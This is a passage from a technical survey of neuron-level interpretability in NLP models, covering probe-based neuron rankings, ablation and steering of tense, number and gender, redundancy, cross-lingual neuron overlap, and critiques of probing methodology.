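| German morphology | 87.3 | 21.8 | 15.7 | 79.3 | 75.4 |
| **Language models** | | | | | |
| English part of speech | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
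| German part of speech | 92.3 | 39.7 | 16.7 | 87.2 | 41.7 |

The same probe did far better with only the top neurons than with only the bottom ones. This was almost guaranteed, because the bottom neurons are those the probe gives tiny weights, so they barely affect its output. Dalvi and colleagues took the result as proof that the ranking was correct, but it mostly confirms that the ranking follows the weights. Antverg and Belinkov later criticized the practice of judging a ranking by the probe that produced it.

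With the new probes, the accuracy gap between the top and bottom neurons for English part of speech in the translation model shrank from 54 points to 8.5. The 200 lowest-ranked neurons were enough to tag four in five words correctly, and the first probe had made little use of them only because better neurons were available. For German morphology the gap was under 4 points, so it hardly mattered which end of the ranking the neurons came from. Dalvi and colleagues concluded that the information is spread across the whole network, but unevenly, with more of it in the top neurons. They didn't report results for random sets of neurons, which would have shown how much the ranking helps.

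On average over the part-of-speech and semantic tasks, the gap with new probes was 12.8 points in the translation models and 25.5 in the language models. Dalvi and colleagues speculated that translation models spread information more widely. They also noted a second possible cause: the translation models process text in both directions and the language models in only one. A one-directional network with otherwise identical layers has half as many neurons, so 10% of them is also a smaller set.

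*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) compared the linear method with a probe designed to work on any subset of neurons. The new probe extracted more information at every size tested, from 10 neurons to all 768. Ranking makes no difference when both probes use all the neurons, so at least part of the improvement must come from a better probe rather than a better choice of neurons.

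### Focused and distributed properties

Dalvi and colleagues also used the weights to measure how many neurons a property involves. For each label, they counted the top neurons needed to cover 25% of its weight mass. Nouns, verbs and adjectives each took several dozen neurons in the translation models. The mark at the end of a sentence, question adverbs such as "where", and German postpositions took fewer than ten each. Among the semantic tags, months of the year took only a couple of neurons, while locations were spread across very many.

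Linguists distinguish closed classes, which have few members and rarely gain new ones, from open classes such as nouns, which often do. The weights follow this distinction, and Dalvi and colleagues describe closed-class properties as focused and open-class ones as distributed. This pattern may reflect vocabulary more than grammar. A neuron that responds to just twelve words can detect the months, but no single neuron could recognize every place name that way. The neuron counts also depend on the penalties, since a stronger L1 term concentrates the weight on fewer neurons.

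Lists of the words that most activated each neuron support both readings. The top ten words for neuron 1925 in the English-French model were nine names of months and "presidential". Neuron 1960 responded to "no", "not", "nothing" and "neither", but also to "whether" and "appeal". Neuron 1902 responded to a more grammatical property, with high positive values on third-person present verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative values on past-tense verbs such as "misappropriated".

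Some neurons were important for several labels. All forms of adjectives shared some top neurons, while comparatives and superlatives also had neurons of their own. In French, several neurons for singular or plural future-tense verbs corresponded to a single neuron for the future tense in general. Dalvi and colleagues concluded that the network represents a hierarchy of linguistic properties. But some overlap would appear anyway, because a probe for singular future verbs and a probe for all future verbs learn from many of the same words.

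### Neurons that recur across models

A probe can only find neurons for properties that someone has labelled. Dalvi and colleagues' second method, cross-model correlation, needs no labels. It assumes that separately trained networks will learn the same important things, so an important neuron in one network should have a close counterpart in another. They divided the training text into three parts, trained a model on each, and scored neuron j of model i as

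score(i, j) = max ρ(M_ij, M_i′j′), over all neurons j′ of all other models i′

M_ij is the list of that neuron's activations over a test text, and ρ is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two neurons' activations rise and fall together perfectly. A neuron's score is its correlation with the best-matching neuron in any other model. A neuron's position in the network doesn't matter, because neuron 12 in one model has no particular connection to neuron 12 in another.

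To test the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues zeroed neurons in the translation models and measured BLEU, a standard score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Zeroing the top 50 of the 2,000 neurons lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, compared with 0.5 points for the bottom 50. Zeroing neurons from the top of the ranking down also made the language models much worse at predicting words. Rankings based on a single model, such as ordering neurons by how much their activation varies, shared less than 10% of their top 50 neurons with the cross-model ranking, and zeroing their top neurons did less damage.

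Many of the top neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence. Dalvi and colleagues had found the same position neurons with a probe. Neuron 1903, for example, is strongly negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle, and strongly positive at the end. Setting it to zero therefore removes information about position and also gives every word the value of a word in mid-sentence. This false information may cause part of the large drop in BLEU.

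Ablating neurons in the order of the part-of-speech or semantic rankings harmed translation less than ablating from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than ablating from its bottom. Ablation by the semantic ranking did slightly more damage than ablation by the part-of-speech ranking. This is expected, because translation requires a lot of information that part-of-speech tagging does not.

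BLEU is also a coarse measure here because it scores the whole translation. Removing verb neurons might ruin the verbs but leave most of a translation intact, just as removing the bed neuron from Zhou and colleagues' image classifier barely changed its overall accuracy. Dalvi and colleagues measured only the overall score, so their ablations don't show whether the model used its top-ranked verb neurons to translate verbs.

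### Changing tense, number and gender

In a companion study, *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2019) looked at specific properties of the translations. They trained 18 LSTM models, three for each of six tasks: translating English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and copying English sentences unchanged. They studied the 500 neurons in the encoder's top layer.

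They first compared four ways of ranking neurons without labels. One used the absolute value of the correlation ρ between neurons in different models, so two neurons also matched if one went up whenever the other went down. A stricter version found a neuron's best match in each of the other models and used the weakest of these correlations, so neurons with a close match in every model ranked highest. A third ranked each neuron by how well all the neurons of another model together could predict it. In an English-Spanish model, erasing the top 50 neurons under any of these three rankings lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3. The fourth method ranked directions in activation space instead of single neurons, and erasing just its top five directions lowered the score by 15 points. Some of the information that matters most for translation is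 therefore encoded in combinations of neurons.

To look for tense neurons, they did use labels, tagging the verbs in a test text by tense and trying to predict the tense from each neuron's activation with a simple classifier. In one English-Arabic model, a top-scoring neuron tended to be positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones, including irregular forms such as "held". It was also wrongly, though weakly, positive on nouns such as "videos", presumably because they end in "s" like many present-tense verbs. They then used cross-model correlation to find this neuron's closest match in each of the other models. In most of the translation models, the match was also among the best neurons at predicting tense, but in two of the three copying models it didn't predict tense at all. Copying requires little information about a verb's tense, so this suggests that the neuron develops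 because translation requires that information.

The researchers then tried to control the output. They first looked for encoder neurons that predicted a property of the translated word, such as whether a Spanish verb was in the past tense. For this they again used a simple classifier on each neuron separately, not Linguistic Correlation Analysis, so the results don't test the weight-based ranking. They next took every source word with one value of the property and set the chosen neurons to

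α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ is the neuron's mean activation for the current value of the property, μ₂ its mean for the desired value, and β a number that the researchers varied. If a neuron averages −0.4 on the past tense and 0.6 on the present, β = −1 gives α = 0.6, the usual value for the present, and β = −2 overshoots to 1.6. The model then produced a new translation, and a change counted as a success if the matching word now had the desired property.

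The best success rates for translation into Spanish were:

| Change | Neurons changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Bau and colleagues report that, of 1,225 past-tense words, 820 became present and 85 remained past. Most of the failures were the 311 words that no longer matched any word with a tense. At the best setting, the overall BLEU score fell by about 2 points. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because changing a single neuron changed the model's output. In some cases, other words in the sentence changed to agree. When "the interested parties" became singular, the Spanish article and adjective became singular too.

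Bau and colleagues suspected that number and gender were harder to control because more neurons represent them, but changing more than five neurons didn't help. Gender was likely also harder to control because most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so the model can often change it only by choosing a different noun. In one example, the translation of "parties" changed from the feminine "partes" to the masculine "partidos", which usually means political parties. In another, the translation of "questions" changed from "cuestiones" to "temas". The low success rate for gender may therefore reflect a lack of suitable synonyms.

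The success rates also don't measure whether the new translation was good. Pushing the number neuron far enough turned "the interested parties" into "Gran útil", roughly "great useful", which is singular but nonsense. Some changes also required activations that the network could never produce itself. An LSTM neuron's output stays between −1 and 1, but the published examples of tense changes used −3 for Spanish, 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. Chinese verbs don't mark tense, so the Chinese result was an expression for an action in progress rather than a past or present form. These examples show that the rest of the model responds to the neuron in a consistent direction, but not that the model normally controls tense through that neuron alone.

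### The first NeuroX tool

Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues (2019) released their methods as *NeuroX*, a program with a visual interface, and presented it at the same conference as the study of Linguistic Correlation Analysis. A user supplied a trained model and some text, then chose whether to rank the neurons by Linguistic Correlation Analysis, cross-model correlation, or statistics from a single model, such as variance.

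The program displayed the text next to the list of ranked neurons. According to MIT News' *Putting neural networks under the microscope*, clicking on a neuron highlighted the words that activated it. The user could also see the neuron's top words, switch it off or give it a new value, and check the effect on the translation and on the model's overall score. For example, someone who suspected that a neuron detected months could look at its top words, notice "presidential" among them, and switch the neuron off to see whether dates came out wrong.

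The developers hoped that people would use the program to shrink models by removing low-ranked neurons, and to reduce gender bias in translation, such as when an online translator renders "doctor" as masculine and "nurse" as feminine in Spanish. The success rate for gender was only 21%, and Belinkov told MIT News that reducing bias was "still a work in progress". The program later became the NeuroX library, whose 2023 version added several other ranking methods. By then most researchers had moved from LSTMs to pretrained transformers, which both 2019 studies had left for future work.

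## Linguistic properties in the neurons of pretrained models, 2020 to 2023

A pretrained model has learned from a very large body of text before it is adapted to a particular task. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied Linguistic Correlation Analysis to four such models: BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words; XLNet, which learns by predicting words one at a time in shuffled order; ELMo, a recurrent network; and T-ELMo, its transformer counterpart. In *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023) extended the work to multilingual models and to RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but a revised training procedure.

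The 2020 study used part-of-speech tagging, semantic tagging and two tasks that involve more syntax, chunking and CCG supertagging. Chunking marks where phrases, such as noun phrases and verb phrases, begin and continue. CCG supertagging gives each word a tag that describes how it combines with its neighbours. In "Musharraf meets Vajpayee in the city of Islamabad", the tag for "meets" shows that the verb takes a subject, an object and a prepositional phrase. The 2023 study added tasks for predicting suffixes and labelling grammatical relations between pairs of words.

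### Small sets that match the whole network

For each task, Durrani and colleagues joined the hidden states of all layers into one long vector per word, trained a probe on it and ranked the neurons by weight. They then trained new probes on the top 1% of neurons, the top 2% and so on, until accuracy came within half a point of the full probe's. These are the numbers of neurons they needed:

| | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
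|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the model | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
| Part of speech | 400 | 400 | 430 | 368 |
| Semantic tags | 400 | 400 | 716 | 307 |
| Chunking | 1,000 | 1,000 | 860 | 983 |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,365 | 1,014 |

The part-of-speech probe scored 95.86% with 400 of BERT's neurons and 96.04% with all 9,984. On XLNet, it scored slightly higher with 400 neurons (96.49%) than with the whole network (96.13%). When the researchers allowed a loss of about two points, 250 neurons were enough for part of speech in BERT and about 700 for CCG.

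The sets for part of speech are nearly the same size in all four models, although the largest models have over three times as many neurons as ELMo. Comparing percentages is therefore misleading, since 368 neurons are 12% of ELMo but 400 are 4% of BERT. The syntactic tasks needed larger sets, which Durrani and colleagues attribute to the tasks' complexity. But CCG also has far more tags than part of speech, and a probe may need more neurons simply to tell more labels apart.

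Probe selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random labels, rose from 14 points with all of BERT's neurons to 32 with the selected 400. Durrani and colleagues took this as a sign that the selected neurons lead to less memorization. But a probe on 400 neurons has only 1/25 as many weights to memorize with, so selectivity would probably rise for any 400 neurons.

### Layers, labels and single neurons

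In the 2023 study, the location of the selected neurons depended on the linguistic property. Neurons for suffixes came mainly from the first two layers of each model. In XLNet and RoBERTa, most neurons for part of speech also came from the lower layers, while most neurons for CCG came from the final layers. The trend was weaker in BERT, where every layer contributed neurons for most tasks. In XLNet, almost none of the selected neurons came from the embedding layer, which holds the word vectors before any transformer block has changed them.

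Durrani and colleagues argue that one probe trained on all layers gives a sharper picture than a separate probe per layer. Earlier layer-by-layer probing of T-ELMo had found nearly equal part-of-speech accuracy at layers 1, 2 and 3, whereas the joint probe took most of its neurons from layer 1. But if all three layers hold the same information, a joint probe can get it from just one of them, so taking most neurons from layer 1 doesn't show that layers 2 and 3 lack it.

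The number of neurons needed also varied by label. As in the LSTM translation models, small closed classes of words needed few. Durrani and colleagues report as few as ten for determiners and for numbers, and many more for nouns and verbs. XLNet used fewer neurons per label than the other models but about the same total for part of speech, so its neurons were more exclusive to particular labels, while BERT's were shared among several.

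Some neurons look very specific. Neuron 193 in layer 1 of RoBERTa is positive on superlatives such as "biggest" and "deadliest", and neuron 651 in layer 2 of XLNet is negative on people's names. But the words a neuron responds to most don't always fit its supposed property. A RoBERTa neuron for gerunds responds most to "exciting", "turning", "seeing", "owning" and "bonuses", and an XLNet neuron for third-person verbs also responds to "installments". Both may be tracking word endings. One of BERT's gerund neurons is in the embedding layer, before any attention block has added context, so it can't be responding to the word's role in the sentence.

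### Redundancy

A probe that needs only 400 neurons might suggest that the other 9,584 have nothing to say about part of speech. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, give reason to doubt this. They ran about 44,000 words of text through BERT and XLNet and grouped neurons whose activations rise and fall together. The distance between neurons x and y was

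distance(x, y) = 1 − |ρ(x, y)|

where ρ is the correlation of their activations. Two neurons that always move together, or always in opposite directions, are at distance 0. The researchers then kept one randomly chosen neuron from each group and trained new probes on what was left. In BERT they could discard 85% of the neurons this way with no loss of average accuracy over their tasks, and in XLNet 92%.

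These discarded neurons were not all copies of the ones kept. The groups behind the 85% figure used a distance threshold of 0.7, which admits correlations as low as about 0.3, where two neurons share only 9% of their variance. The result is better read as evidence that the 1,500 or so remaining neurons together still held everything the probes needed. With a stricter threshold of 0.3, about 95% of the groups lay within one layer or two adjacent ones. Each transformer block adds its output to the vector it receives, so some of this similarity between neighbouring layers probably comes from the same value being carried forward.

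A small sufficient set of neurons may not be the only one, because neurons can be redundant. Like the sentiment neuron in the LSTM, a neuron can be sufficient without being necessary. If neurons A and B always have the same activation, a ranking that puts A first and B last may have found a real tense neuron, but a new probe trained without A would be just as accurate because it could use B. If a sufficient set contains 20 neurons and each has one such duplicate, there are 2²⁰ equally good sets, over a million.

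When Dalvi and colleagues selected neurons for particular tasks, they said they aimed to find "only one minimal set". Keeping 97% of full performance took 290 neurons for part of speech in BERT and 750 for chunking. Some sentence-level tasks took far fewer, such as 10 for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. For those tasks, however, they had first fine-tuned the model (trained it further on the task itself), which probably concentrated the information needed in a few neurons.

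### Whether "few" means "localized"

A property can be called "localized" because a few neurons are enough to predict it, which the small sets do show. But the word usually suggests that the property is in those neurons and not elsewhere. A researcher can test this stronger claim by training new probes on neurons that the ranking did not choose. If the property is localized in this sense, those probes should fail.

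Durrani and colleagues repeated the 2019 tests of top and bottom neurons and added random sets. The table gives their part-of-speech accuracies, in percent, first with the original probe and all but 20% of the neurons set to zero, then with new probes trained on just 5% of the neurons:

| | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 96.2 | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| **Original probe** | | | |
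| Top 20% | 90.2 | 92.3 | 91.9 |
| Random 20% | 28.5 | 58.2 | 44.6 |
| Bottom 20% | 16.9 | 44.6 | 23.1 |
| **New probe** | | | |
| Top 5% | 95.9 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Random 5% | 94.1 | 95.2 | 94.4 |
| Bottom 5% | 93.2 | 91.2 | 93.2 |

With the original probe, the top neurons seem to hold nearly everything. Part of that gap comes from the way the researchers chose the penalties on the probe's weights. They tried many combinations and kept the one with the highest score on

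½ (A_top − A_bottom) − ½ (A_none − A_penalized)

A_top and A_bottom are the accuracies with only the top and bottom 20% of neurons, and the second bracket is the accuracy lost by using penalties. The search therefore favoured probes with a wide accuracy gap between top and bottom neurons, and the ablation then measured the same gap on new text.

With new probes, the gap almost disappears. A random 5% of the neurons comes within 3 points of the top 5% in all three models for part of speech, semantic tags and chunking (with 10% of neurons). The ranking made practically no difference for English part of speech in multilingual BERT, where accuracy was 94.60% with the top neurons, 94.55% with random ones, 94.48% with the bottom ones and 94.48% with the whole network. Durrani and colleagues conclude that a network contains many subsets of neurons with the same information.

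These small gaps slightly understate the value of the top neurons. Recognizing the word alone is enough to get most tags right, so sets of neurons can differ by only a few percentage points. In BERT, the random set made 5.9 errors per hundred words, over 40% more than the top set's 4.1. The top neurons are better, but the property is not confined to them.

### Fine-tuning

The same kind of test shows how fine-tuning changes a model. Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on sentence-level tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, and then ranked the neurons again. The part-of-speech accuracies of new probes on the top and bottom 5% were:

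| | BERT, top / bottom | XLNet, top / bottom | RoBERTa, top / bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 95.9 / 93.2 | 96.5 / 91.2 | 96.5 / 93.2 |
| Paraphrase detection | 95.9 / 93.1 | 95.2 / 78.8 | 95.2 / 91.1 |
| Sentiment | 95.9 / 93.4 | 95.0 / 35.2 | 95.7 / 60.4 |
| Matching questions to answers | 96.1 / 93.5 | 94.7 / 10.4 | 95.8 / 84.3 |

Fine-tuning hardly changed BERT. In XLNet and RoBERTa, the top neurons lost at most two points, but the bottom neurons sometimes lost most of their information about part of speech. In these two models, the top-ranked neurons for linguistic tasks were also found in lower layers than before. Durrani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes linguistic information less distributed and leaves the higher layers for the new task.

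The movement of information between layers may account for much of the fall. If fine-tuning erases part-of-speech information from the upper layers, the new ranking will put upper-layer neurons at the bottom, and a probe on them will do badly even if the information is still spread widely through the lower layers. Probing random sets of neurons from the lower layers alone would show whether the information is still widely spread there or has become concentrated in fewer neurons.

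### One Gaussian per label

The sets above contain hundreds of neurons because the method adds neurons in a fixed order, in percentage steps. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues looked for much smaller sets, using a probe that is trained once and can then evaluate any combination of neurons.

Sorting activations by label gives a cloud of points for each label. Their probe describes each cloud with a multivariate Gaussian, the extension of the bell curve to many dimensions. For label v it has a mean vector μ_v and a covariance matrix S_v, which records how widely each neuron varies and how each pair of neurons varies together. The density at a vector h is

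N(h | μ_v, S_v) = |2πS_v|^(−1/2) · exp(−½ (h − μ_v)ᵀ S_v⁻¹ (h − μ_v))

It is highest at the mean and falls as h moves away, faster in directions in which the cloud is narrow. Bayes' rule turns the densities into a probability for each label:

p(v | h) = p(v) · N(h | μ_v, S_v) / Σ_v′ p(v′) · N(h | μ_v′, S_v′)

where p(v) is how common the label is and the sum runs over all labels.

Because the distributions are Gaussian, one can get the exact distribution for a subset of the neurons without retraining, by deleting the other neurons' entries from μ_v and their rows and columns from S_v. For example, neuron 3 in the made-up table of nouns and verbs has activations 2, 3, 1 on nouns and 1, 0, 2 on verbs. The means are 2 and 1, and both variances are 2/3. For a new word with activation 3, the noun density is proportional to exp(−0.75) ≈ 0.47 and the verb density to exp(−3) ≈ 0.05. If nouns and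 verbs are equally common, the word is a noun with probability 0.47 / 0.52, or about 90%.

This makes it feasible to run a greedy search, which adds the best remaining neuron one at a time. The researchers added 50 neurons, each time choosing the one that led the probe to give the highest probability to the correct labels of held-out words. Unlike a linear probe, this probe can also use a neuron whose mean is the same for two labels but whose spread differs. Its weakness is that it needs 296,064 parameters per label for a 768-neuron layer, while some labels had only a few hundred examples. The researchers therefore combined the measured means and covariances with a prior, a default estimate that matters most when data are scarce.

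They tested 36 languages from Universal Dependencies, including Afrikaans, Finnish and Hindi. The attributes included number, gender, case, tense, person, mood, aspect, voice, definiteness and animacy, though not every language had all of them. They tested ten attributes in Czech but only number in Afrikaans. They compared the last layer of multilingual BERT with fastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context.

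They mainly used normalized mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about a label that the neurons remove. Accuracy was a poor measure. In Latin, the probe scored slightly over 65%, but always guessing the most common label also scored 65%, and the mutual information was about zero. On average, adding more neurons helped little beyond about 35 of BERT's 768, or about 10 for fastText. For English, two BERT neurons largely separated present from past tense.

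The figure of 35 depends on the probe. Adding a neuron can never reduce the true information, but the Gaussian probe's estimate often fell as neurons were added, because many activations don't follow a bell curve. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore reported the best value reached so far, which can only rise or stay level. A level curve may mean that the remaining neurons add nothing, or that the probe can no longer make use of them. (The probe is also prone to memorizing words, which the next section takes up.)

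Random sets help here too. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* reports the mutual information that newly trained linear probes found in random sets of multilingual BERT's neurons, averaged over six pairs of a language and an attribute:

| Random neurons | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | All 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty removed | 10% | 36% | 52% | 70% | 79% | 81% |

The two best neurons in Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' search removed about 15% on average, more than ten random neurons did. The comparison is rough because the languages and attributes differ, but it suggests that some neurons are much more informative than most. Still, a random third of the layer provides most of the information that the whole layer does. Morphology in BERT is therefore unevenly spread across neurons, but these results don't show that it is localized.

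### Overlap across languages

In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) tested whether multilingual models encode a grammatical category, such as number, in the same neurons across languages. They studied 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories, using the last layer of multilingual BERT and of two sizes of XLM-R, the multilingual version of RoBERTa.

The researchers used the probe from *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, which drops the Gaussian assumption. This linear probe is trained on a different random subset of neurons at each step, with the others set to zero, so it learns weights that work for any subset. It also learns how often to include each neuron. The researchers then ran a greedy search for the 50 most informative neurons per language and category. To limit memorization, they split the data by dictionary form, so no word had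 forms in both the training and test sets.

On average, two languages shared about 20% of their top 50 neurons for a category, or 10 neurons. Two random sets of 50 from 768 would share about 3. The share of language pairs with a statistically significant overlap, after a correction for the many comparisons, varied greatly:

| | Language pairs | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
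| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Mood | 105 | 0% | 7% | 5% |

Overlap was greater between closely related languages and for languages with more training text. It was usually smaller for categories with many possible values, such as case. Stańczak and colleagues also conclude that larger models share fewer neurons across languages, perhaps because a small model has to reuse what it learns. Eleven of the 14 categories fit this conclusion, but number and part of speech show the opposite pattern, and these two account for almost half of all the pairs tested.

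For most categories, most language pairs showed no significant overlap. This doesn't prove that the languages use different neurons, because a greedy search skips neurons that are redundant with those it has already picked. If neurons A and B both respond to number in Spanish and French, the search may pick A for Spanish and B for French, and count no overlap. Antverg and Belinkov found that the answer depends heavily on the ranking. Probeless scores each neuron separately by its difference in means, so redundant neurons get similar ranks. With this method, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons for number in layer 7 of multilingual BERT, compared with 13 expected by chance. The Gaussian ranking rarely gave consistent neurons across languages.

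Later studies linked shared neurons more closely to model behavior. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) measured how individual neurons affect a model's choice of verb form, and found that the neurons involved in agreement were shared across languages in models that predict the next word. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) studied BLOOM, an open multilingual model, at different points in its training. The overlap in neurons between languages tended to grow, with some sudden drops, and was highly correlated with how well skills learned in one language carried over to others.

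Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared directions in activation space instead of shared neurons. Using sparse autoencoders on Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, they found directions for number, gender and tense shared by many languages. Ablating only these multilingual features reduced classifiers to near-chance performance across languages. A direction can involve hundreds of neurons, so two languages can share one even when their lists of top neurons overlap little.

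## Encoded information and used information: the critique of neuron rankings

By 2020, researchers could rank a transformer's neurons for a linguistic property by the weights of a linear probe (Linguistic Correlation Analysis) or by a greedy search with the Gaussian probe. They judged each ranking by how well the probe that produced it predicted the property from the top-ranked neurons alone. Antverg and Belinkov raised two objections to this practice in a paper that appeared online in 2021 and at ICLR in 2022.

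Using probes to rank neurons has two problems. First, a probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the neurons it receives, so a good probe can do well with badly chosen neurons and a poor one can do badly with ideal neurons. Second, a probe only shows that information is encoded, meaning that a classifier can read it from the activations. The model may never use that information. Other researchers had already made this second point about whole vectors, but studies of individual neurons had largely neglected it.

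### Probeless

Antverg and Belinkov wanted to include a ranking that didn't come from either probe. Their method, Probeless, compares the mean activations under different labels:

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|, over all pairs of labels z and z′

As before, q(z) is the mean vector for the label z. The result, r, has one score per neuron. The neuron with the highest score comes first. In the made-up model with three neurons, the means were q(noun) = (5.0, 1.0, 2.0) and q(verb) = (5.0, −1.0, 1.0), so

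r = (|5.0 − 5.0|, |1.0 − (−1.0)|, |2.0 − 1.0|) = (0, 2, 1)

Neuron 2 ranks first and neuron 3 second. Neuron 1 has the largest activations of the three, but it scores zero because its mean activation is the same for nouns and verbs.

Probeless is very fast because it only requires averaging and sorting, but it doesn't account for how widely each neuron's activations vary. If neuron 3's activations were all ten times larger, its means would be 20 and 10, and its score of 10 would rank it above neuron 2, even though its noun and verb activations would overlap just as much as before.

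The score has another weakness with three labels, because it then depends only on the highest and lowest means. Means of 0, 0 and 3 give 0 + 3 + 3 = 6, and means of 0, 1.5 and 3 give 1.5 + 1.5 + 3 = 6. A neuron that doesn't separate two of the labels can therefore score as high as one that separates all three.

### Separating the ranking from the classifier

Antverg and Belinkov tested multilingual BERT on nine languages: Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. They examined the attributes available in each language at layers 2, 7 and 12, which gave 156 combinations.

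For each combination they produced a linear, a Gaussian and a Probeless ranking. They also reversed each ranking, so that the supposedly worst neurons came first, and added a random order. They then gave up to 150 of the top neurons from each of these seven orders to both a linear and a Gaussian classifier. Changing the ranking while keeping the classifier fixed, or the reverse, shows how each affects accuracy.

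The results fell into three patterns. In almost half of the combinations, all three rankings beat the random order, which in turn beat all three reversed rankings, as expected if the choice of neurons mattered most.

In a second group, beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian classifier did better with neurons taken in random or even reversed rank order than the linear classifier did with the top neurons from its own ranking. Someone who compared only the two original methods, each with its own classifier, would have credited the Gaussian ranking with a success that came mostly from the Gaussian classifier.

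The remaining combinations had the opposite problem. The Gaussian classifier soon failed as neurons were added, sometimes becoming less accurate than always guessing the most common label. The linear classifier did better with neurons chosen at random or from the bottom of a ranking than the Gaussian one did with its own top-ranked neurons. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had attributed such failures to activations that don't follow a bell curve, and *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* later supported this explanation.

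The rankings were still informative. When Antverg and Belinkov held the classifier fixed, each ranking was significantly better than the random order, and the random order was significantly better than the reversed ranking. In every combination, the three methods also shared more neurons than chance would predict. If each method picked 100 of 768 neurons at random, the three would share 100³ / 768² ≈ 1.7 neurons on average.

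No ranking was best in every case. The linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when it used few neurons, but its own ranking was better when it used more. Probeless usually did worse than both. A likely reason is that its top neurons may include near-copies of one another, which together give a classifier little more information than one of them would.

### Selectivity and memorization

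Antverg and Belinkov attributed the Gaussian classifier's success with badly chosen neurons to its low selectivity. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as how much better a probe does on real labels than on random ones. They called the random-label task a control task, and for part of speech they drew the random tags with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags.

Selectivity can change the conclusion of a probing study. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe predicted parts of speech less accurately from the second layer of ELMo than from the first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second layer. The first layer's small advantage in accuracy could come from words being easier to identify there, rather than from a better representation of parts of speech.

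A probe's size also affects its selectivity. When Hewitt and Liang shrank a probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 points, while accuracy on real tags fell by only 0.1 points. The larger probe had far more capacity than the task required.

In Antverg and Belinkov's study, the linear classifier was more selective than the Gaussian one in every combination and with every ranking, above a certain number of neurons. The linear classifier also has far fewer parameters. For 150 neurons, it stores about 150 weights per label, while the Gaussian classifier stores 150 means and 11,325 variances and covariances.

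Most of the part-of-speech combinations were in the group where the Gaussian classifier did better even with bad neurons. This makes memorization a plausible explanation, which helps a lot with part of speech because the data include many function words. Low selectivity alone shows only that a probe can memorize, not that it did so on the real task.

### Zeroing neurons and shifting their means

To find out which neurons the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov took the output of layer 2, 7 or 12, changed the activations of the top-ranked neurons for all words that had the attribute, and let the rest of the model predict the words. They didn't hide any words from the model, so it only had to reproduce its input. In these experiments, a neuron therefore counts as used only if changing it affects how the model reproduces a word, which may differ from how the model predicts a missing word from context.

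They measured the error rate, which is the share of predictions that differ from the true word, and the share of predictions with the correct lemma (dictionary form) but the wrong value. In a test of tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts as correct lemma, wrong value, while changing it to "make" or "prepared" counts only as an error. They checked the predictions with spaCy, an automatic language analyser, which limited the tests to English, Spanish and French.

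The simpler intervention was zeroing. The other, which Antverg and Belinkov call translation in the geometric sense, shifts each chosen neuron from the mean of its current label z towards the mean of another label z′:

new activation = old activation + α · (q(z′) − q(z))

The coefficient α differs between neurons. It falls on a logarithmic scale from β for the highest-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest-ranked.

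In the made-up model, shifting a noun with an activation of 1.0 on neuron 2 towards "verb" with α = 1 gives a new activation of 1.0 + 1 × (−1.0 − 1.0) = −1.0, the verb mean. With α = 8, the new activation is 1.0 + 8 × (−2.0) = −15.0, far outside the data's range of −1.2 to 1.2. Antverg and Belinkov tried values of β from 1 to 12 and chose 8. Lower values produced fewer of the intended changes, and higher values produced more but also widened the gap between the intended changes and all errors.

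Bau and colleagues also used label means to control tense, number and gender in translation models, but they set a neuron to the same value for every word. Antverg and Belinkov's formula adds a shift to each word's own activation, which preserves some of the differences between words. It extends a method that Gonen and colleagues used in 2020 to change the language of a word in multilingual BERT. Gonen and colleagues shifted all neurons with one coefficient, whereas Antverg and Belinkov shifted only the top-ranked neurons and moved the highest-ranked furthest.

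The two interventions had very different effects. For Spanish gender in layer 2, with the top 50 neurons from Probeless, the results were:

| | Correct lemma, wrong value | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| Setting neurons to zero | 0% | 1% |
| Shifting neurons towards the other gender | 37% | 49% |

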